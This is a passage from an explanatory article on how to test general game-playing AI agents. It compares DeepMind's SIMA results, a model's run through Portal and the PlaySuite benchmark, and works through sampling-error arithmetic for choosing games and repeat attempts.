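Google DeepMind's SIMA agents see what a player sees, use an ordinary keyboard and mouse, and act while the game keeps running. The first version learned from nine three-dimensional games. Google DeepMind (2024) found that it outperformed agents that had each trained on a single game, even on that game. Versions trained without one of the games did nearly as well on that game, on average, as an agent trained specifically for it. This is much more direct evidence that skills carry over between games than finishing one game can provide.

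*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a successor to the first SIMA, built on Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and faster models. The team trained it mainly on recordings of people playing, then let it practise tasks with rewards. It receives no coordinates or other hidden information from the game. In games it had trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and came close to experienced human players, though it remained weak at combat.

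The team also tested SIMA 2 on *ASKA*, a recent game about building a Viking village, and *Minecraft*, neither of which it had trained on. In *Minecraft*, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories. People with general gaming experience but no experience of these two games succeeded on their first attempts at about 32% of a sample of *ASKA* tasks and 19% of the *Minecraft* tasks. The team warn against comparing these figures too closely with the agent's, because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to search in the wrong places.

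These were short tasks, such as gathering wood or finding a campfire. The longest stretch of a story game that the team describe is the first 15 to 20 minutes of *The Gunk*, during which a person told SIMA 2 what to do along the way. Astra finished a whole game from one instruction, but with pauses and coordinates that SIMA 2 didn't have, so the two achievements hardly overlap. Some of the SIMA tasks had to be done within three seconds, while Astra averaged more than 20 seconds between moves. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called playing in real time from pictures alone "hard mode", according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. By that standard, Astra played *Portal* under easier conditions.

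The SIMA researchers also tested Gemini models without the game training. Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Pro model at 7.0%, despite considerable work on the instructions. The researchers concluded that training on text and images doesn't teach a model to act competently in a three-dimensional world, so it has to learn this separately.

The *Portal* run makes this conclusion seem less certain. Astra, which OpenAI sells as a general model, managed long sequences of movement and aiming in three dimensions. But Astra is much newer than the Gemini models in that test, and OpenAI trained it to operate computers, which may have taught it some of the same skills. cozyblaze's controller also made quick reactions unnecessary and turned the camera by exact angles. Someone could test the conclusion by giving Astra the SIMA tasks twice, once in real time and once with pauses.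 If Astra did well only with pauses, it would mostly be lacking speed.

Google DeepMind's latest account of the project, *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), reports no new success rates. It says that a truly general gaming agent would work with existing games without any changes to their code, whereas *Portal*'s code was changed for cozyblaze's run. It also describes plans to use an offline copy of *EVE Online*, a space game whose player-run economy has developed for more than twenty years, to study memory, planning over months and dealings with many other players, all of which are absent from *Portal*.

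### What a fair test would need

A test of general game playing needs many games and the same harness for all of them. Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026) built something close to this in *PlaySuite*, which they present as a return to the idea behind OpenAI Universe. They collected 5,734 small games by independent developers, most of which have probably never had a walkthrough. Every model receives pictures and whatever instructions the developer wrote, and replies with ordinary key presses and mouse movements. The games pause while the model thinks, as *Portal* did.

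Since these games have no common scoring system, a second AI model watches a video of each attempt and rates progress on a scale from none to completed. Its ratings were within one step of a human's in 90.4% of comparisons, while two humans' ratings were that close in 93.0%. The scale also gives partial credit for unfinished attempts, whereas "finished *Portal*" is a yes-or-no result.

The fourteen models in the test did badly. Without a record of its earlier moves, the best one made at least partial progress, such as reaching a new area or a higher score, in 19.5% of attempts at the larger group of games. Puzzle games were among the hardest, with an average of 10.0% across the models. One model correctly noted the instruction to move with the arrow keys, then kept pressing "d" although nothing happened. All fourteen were fairly small models that anyone can download, so these results don't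 show how Astra would do.

Varghese and colleagues also worked out how many games are needed to compare models. They drew random samples from their collection and checked whether each sample ranked the models in the same order as the full set. With 50 games, the order was usually broadly right, but the top-ranked model was correct only 49% of the time. With 2,000 games, it was correct 87.5% of the time. Since 50 games can't reliably separate the leading models, success in *Portal* alone can't show that Astra is better than its rivals.

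Finishing full-length games costs far more than playing small ones for a while, so a tester would have to choose between trying more games and repeating the same ones. For *G* randomly chosen games with *r* attempts at each, the typical error in the model's average success rate is

error = √(B/G + W/(G × r))

*B* measures how much the model's true success rate differs from game to game, and *W* measures how much luck affects the result within each game. Repeating a game reduces only the effect of luck. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of runs on half of all games and 10% of runs on the other half, so *B* is 0.16 and *W* is 0.09. The tester can do 200 runs.

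| Games | Attempts at each | Typical error in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 13 percentage points |
| 40 | 5 | 7 percentage points |
| 200 | 1 | 4 percentage points |

Testing a model once on each of 200 games gives the best estimate of its average success rate. But it can't distinguish a model that is reliable in half the games and nearly always fails in the rest from one that has an even chance in every game, because both would succeed about half the time. Forty games with five attempts at each would be a sensible compromise, since five attempts are usually enough to tell whether the model can handle a game.

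The tester should fix the harness before choosing the games, so that nobody can add a tool after seeing where a model gets stuck, as happened with the boulder switches. Pictures, a keyboard and a mouse would work for nearly any computer game, but most games don't display exact coordinates. Some of the games should be three-dimensional, and some should be new enough that no model has read about them. The tester could run fast-action games twice, with and without pauses. Each attempt would need the same spending limit, and the tester would have to publish every failure.

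At the API-equivalent price of the *Portal* run, 200 attempts would cost about $114,000. That is too much for most hobbyists, but it is only about four to six times the $26,000 and $19,000 that ARC Prize lists for Astra's best result with each of its two harnesses.
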